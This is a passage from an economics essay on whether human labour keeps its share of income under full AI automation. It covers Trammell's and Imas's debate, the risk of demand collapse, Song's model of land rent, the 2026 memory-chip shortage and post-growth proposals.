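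People may be harder to replace than a soft drink. Trammell grants that audiences spend more to watch people play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. He thinks even an immense effort to invent better entertainment might not produce anything audiences enjoy more than watching the best human players. In most other cases, he thinks, being human offers less protection against being replaced.

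#### Time

A human-intrinsic good also takes up the buyer's time. In another version of Trammell's model, *L* is the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-intrinsic goods and *N* is the quality of what machines offer:

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

When machine-made goods are plentiful, e^(−*K*) is close to zero. Time spent with machines is then worth about *N* to her, compared with 1 for the same time spent on human-intrinsic goods. If *N* is 0.8, she gives all her time to human-intrinsic goods, but if *N* is 1.2, she gives them none, even if they are free. Real people like variety and would switch more gradually. But the model shows how better machines could lower the value of human company even if that company gets no worse. Trammell's example is a passenger who prefers a driverless taxi and would not take a ride with a human driver even for free.

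#### Contests and other scarce things

Some machine-made services could stay valuable because people use them against one another. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each buy 100 hours from machine lawyers. If both buy 200 hours instead, neither is more likely to win, but a company that cut back alone would be at a disadvantage. In the case Trammell considers most natural, doubling the supply of such a service halves its price, so total spending on it stays the same. That would keep the labour share of income below 100 percent without driving it to zero. But if the side that spent most in a war were almost certain to win, spending on machines could take a growing share of income indefinitely.

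People could also spend their money on natural beaches, patented products and raw materials instead of human work. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of American GDP today. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector amount to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

#### Rivalry in wealth

People who want to outdo their neighbours can hire more servants or own more companies. Money spent on servants goes to wages, but once robots can build robots, money invested in companies need not. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who compete by investing, because those who compete by spending have less left to invest. In principle, two rivals who compete by investing could eventually bring labour's share of income close to zero.

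Wages can rise even if labour's share of output falls. If output rose a hundredfold and the labour share fell from 60 percent to 3 percent, total wages would be five times as high. Trammell thinks wages could rise after full automation, though he doesn't rule out that they could fall to zero.

### Imas's answer and Trammell's rejoinder

Imas replies that he and Trammell are asking different questions. Trammell asks what happens to the labour share in the very long run. Imas accepts that it may fall. He claims only that human-intrinsic goods will take a growing share of spending and provide a substantial share of jobs in rich countries.

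He also thinks the decline of artisans in the industrial age is poor evidence about the future. Once factories sold cheap chairs, most people were too poor to pay extra for handmade ones. When people have all the factory chairs they want, they may start buying from craftsmen again. Billionaires already buy handmade clothes, original art and meals that chefs prepare for them. The argument doesn't depend on everyone becoming an artist, because education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

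In a comment below the essay, Trammell answered that his question is the one that matters for the future labour share. AI will make existing goods cheaper and people richer, but it will also speed up the invention of new goods, which Imas's model leaves out. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods in every period since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors gave them other things to buy.

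He therefore objects to using billionaires as a guide. An American with an income of $40,000 in 2026 is as rich as a great lord in medieval England by some measures, but you could not work out how much she spends on servants by studying the lord's household. She has a car, a telephone and a washing machine, none of which the lord had.

That is a strong objection to comparing rich and poor people at one moment, but Trammell's historical evidence can't settle the dispute either. Human performers are only a small part of what Imas has in mind. And as Trammell pointed out in the discussion with Patel, machines have never made anything without people somewhere in the supply chain. About half of what Americans spend on computers and electronic products still goes to labour, if suppliers' workers are included. The past therefore contains no example of what people buy when machines can do everything.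 The 50 million jobs don't measure a taste for human company either, since schools and hospitals employ people mainly because machines can't yet do the work.

By June 2026 Imas was also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Trammell was head of economics at Epoch AI. They agreed on more in conversation than in writing. Imas accepted that if the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough and that of human-intrinsic goods does not, the labour share goes to zero however much people like human service. Trammell still expected the labour share to fall but said it "could go either way."

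Imas stressed how little economists know. He proposed asking customers what they would pay for a fully automated service and what they would pay if a person still did one part of it, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis. If patients would pay much more to have the doctor explain it, her job could survive even if everything else she does were automated. Nobody has collected such data across the economy.

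The three men also discussed owners who never have enough. Suppose one investor starts with 1 percent of all wealth, and her fortune grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent. After about 99 years, she would own half of all wealth. Her tastes would then largely determine what the economy produces, and if she wanted only more machines, it would mostly make machines.

Imas answered that such people have been unusual, since great industrialists have generally wanted admiration, and many gave their money away or built libraries. He added that once most people have enough of what capital produces, the return on capital falls and its owners have less reason to save. Patel replied that the industrialists gave their fortunes away because they were going to die, and that a longer life or a well-designed trust could remove that limit. Imas said he had no answer if wealth became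 so concentrated that a few exceptions were enough to matter. The example depends on a century of unusually high returns, which few family fortunes have earned.

### Could demand collapse?

The opposite worry is that machines could produce plenty and nobody would buy it, because workers who want goods would have lost their wages and owners with money would want nothing more. The Triple Revolution committee feared something similar in 1964. A widely read scenario by Citrini revived the idea in 2026, describing a recession caused by AI replacing office workers.

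Imas had worked out what such a collapse would require. A simple version of the argument assumes that workers spend everything they earn and owners spend a fixed amount. If *s* is the labour share, then

total income = *s* × total income + owners' spending

so

total income = owners' spending / (1 − *s*)

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of total income and spend all of it, while owners spend 40. Total income is then 100. If automation cuts the labour share to 20 percent and owners still spend 40, total income falls to 50, although the machines could produce more than before. To keep income at 100, owners would have to double their spending to 80.

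Imas listed the conditions in *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, an interview published in the newsletter empiricrafting. Owners must spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than workers do, and at some point they must stop wanting more. Interest rates must be unable to fall far enough to turn owners' savings into investment. Finally, the central bank and the government must both fail to respond effectively.

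He thinks this combination is unlikely. Owners who had enough cars and houses could still compete for exclusive things, as the buyers in his earlier experiment did. Patel finds it hard to believe that investors would stop building data centres just as machines became able to do almost any work. A government could also tax the owners and give the money to people who would spend it. This would be easier to afford than in an ordinary recession because output would be higher.

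Governments don't always do what they can afford, so policy could still fail for some years. But a permanent collapse would require owners who already had everything they wanted to leave valuable machines idle rather than spend, invest or give away what the machines produced. Leontief described a more plausible danger in his fable of the horses. The economy could keep growing as owners bought from one another, while people who owned nothing could buy very little.

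### Cheap goods and scarce assets

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, turns from the labour share to the rent on assets in fixed supply. The model has machine-made goods, a fixed asset such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume directly or use to make goods. As technology improves, each machine-made good takes less of the resource to make. Song shows that whether this eventually makes people feel rich in everything except land, and so drives up rents, depends on how much more they buy.

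If people always want to spend the same amount on land as on consuming the resource directly, the rule is

total rent on land = total resource − resource spent on machine-made goods

Suppose the country has 100 units of the resource and uses 40 of them to make goods. The rent on land is 60. Then the cost of making each good falls by 90 percent:

| Purchases of machine-made goods after the fall in cost | Resource spent on them | Rent on land |
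|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 8 | 92 |
| Ten times as many | 40 | 60 |
| Fifteen times as many | 60 | 40 |

If people buy only twice as many goods, they have more money left over and bid up the price of land. If they buy fifteen times as many, goods take a larger share of the country's resources than before, even though each one is much cheaper. Song calls machine-made goods abundant only if total spending on them falls towards zero, however low their price.

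When everyone is alike, the threshold is the same as in Trammell's model. Rent rises if doubling the quantity of machine-made goods lowers the value of an additional unit by more than half, and falls if the drop is smaller. New goods can therefore hold down rents as well as wages, because they give people something else to buy.

#### Who owns the land

Ownership matters as much as cost. Once spending on machine-made goods has settled, each family's share of the land it can use depends on its share of other purchasing power and its share of land ownership. If the two count equally, a family with 80 percent of the purchasing power and 20 percent of the land can use half the land. Its neighbours, with 20 percent of the purchasing power and 80 percent of the land, can use the other half. If the government then divides ownership of the land equally, the first family's share of use rises to 65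 percent and the neighbours' falls to 35 percent. The reform makes land ownership more equal but access to land less equal, because the neighbours' larger holding had made up for their lower purchasing power.

More often, the same people are rich in both. Dividing the land equally would then narrow the gap, and a new kind of income that went to existing owners would widen it.

In their conversation with Patel, Imas and Trammell discussed how to spread ownership. Imas worries that people who live on a government cheque would depend on whoever was in power, and sees an advantage in giving them shares, which would be their own property. But it is hard to know which shares will be valuable. Trammell thinks broad funds will mostly solve this, since well under a fifth of the value of larger American companies is in private firms that ordinary savers can't easily invest in.

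The same problem is harder for poor countries. Imas says his account works best for rich countries, whose citizens can afford one another's services. A country that depends on exporting factory goods could lose its foreign customers if they began making those goods with robots, and this could happen before its own people could afford one another's services. Trammell suggests that such countries invest in the AI supply chain early, because even modest savings could buy a great deal if machine-made goods became very cheap.

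#### The memory-chip shortage

Computing can be cheap and still earn the owners of computers a large rent. Song distinguishes a fixed stock of computers from a limit on what they can produce. If better software lets the same computers do more work and demand doesn't grow, their rent can fall to almost nothing. The rent lasts if users keep reaching the limit on capacity.

The supply of memory chips reached such a limit in 2026. Companies bought so many for AI data centres that phones and computers became more expensive. An extra $30 for memory would raise the price of a $150 phone by 20 percent but that of a $1,000 phone by only 3 percent, so the shortage probably hurts buyers of cheap phones most.

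Progress in one use of chips has therefore made another use more expensive. The shortage may not last, because manufacturers can build more chip factories, whereas nobody can make more land. It will last longer if AI companies find new uses for memory faster than the factories open. AI companies seem to be finding new uses for computing in general faster than its supply grows. Patel noted in June that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip several years old, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though far more chips, and better ones, had come onto the market.

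### The post-growth view

Musk and his critics mostly ask whether production can catch up with wants, while economists in the post-growth school question whether that should be the goal. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits. They contrast this with the "radical abundance" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects from AI.

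They doubt that efficiency will reduce the burden on the environment. A factory that halves its energy use per product may sell more than twice as many products, which would raise its total energy use. The last row of Song's table shows this possibility. They propose firm caps on energy and material use, including limits on data centres, because a cap holds however much demand grows.

A legal cap would create scarcity. If a country allowed its data centres a fixed amount of electricity, companies would compete for it, and whoever held the permits would earn a scarcity rent. The government could sell the permits and share out the money, but it would still have to decide whether a hospital or a film studio got the power. Supporters of caps argue that the environmental damage occurs whether or not anyone pays for it, so permits reveal a scarcity that prices had not reflected.

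O'Neill and colleagues also separate needs from wants, much as Keynes did. They write that markets respond to people's ability to pay and to wants shaped by advertising, and that people don't always want what would do them most good. They propose "collective self-limitation," in which communities decide together what is enough. Sahlins thought hunter-gatherers had taken this approach, which doesn't depend on wants running out on their own.

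The proposal is weakest on the evidence about wellbeing. O'Neill and colleagues report the post-growth argument that extra income does little for people once their needs are met. But in smartphone surveys, Killingsworth and others found that wellbeing keeps rising with income for most people, though the gains are small. People who would enjoy a larger income may reasonably refuse a limit that their neighbours have voted for. However, much of what they enjoy may be having more than others, in which case they would lose less if everyone accepted the same limit.

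O'Neill and colleagues suggest that very capable AI might let societies allocate resources according to need instead of price, because it could handle calculations that earlier planners could not. More computing power might well produce a better plan, but it would not determine whether one person's need for a larger flat should outweigh another's need for a shorter journey to work. Robbins's problem of choosing between uses would remain, and citizens would have to settle it by voting instead of paying, as they do now.

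Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about making work optional. They compared 417 occupations using estimates of which jobs machines could do. In estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be those people found least satisfying and meaningful. With estimates from 2023, the relation weakened or even reversed, as AI began to threaten the work of teachers and therapists. O'Neill and colleagues would therefore use the gains from AI to guarantee people useful jobs rather than pay everyone a basic income. The guarantee would keep some work in human hands because workers want to do it, whereas Imas expects customers' preference for human workers to keep it there.
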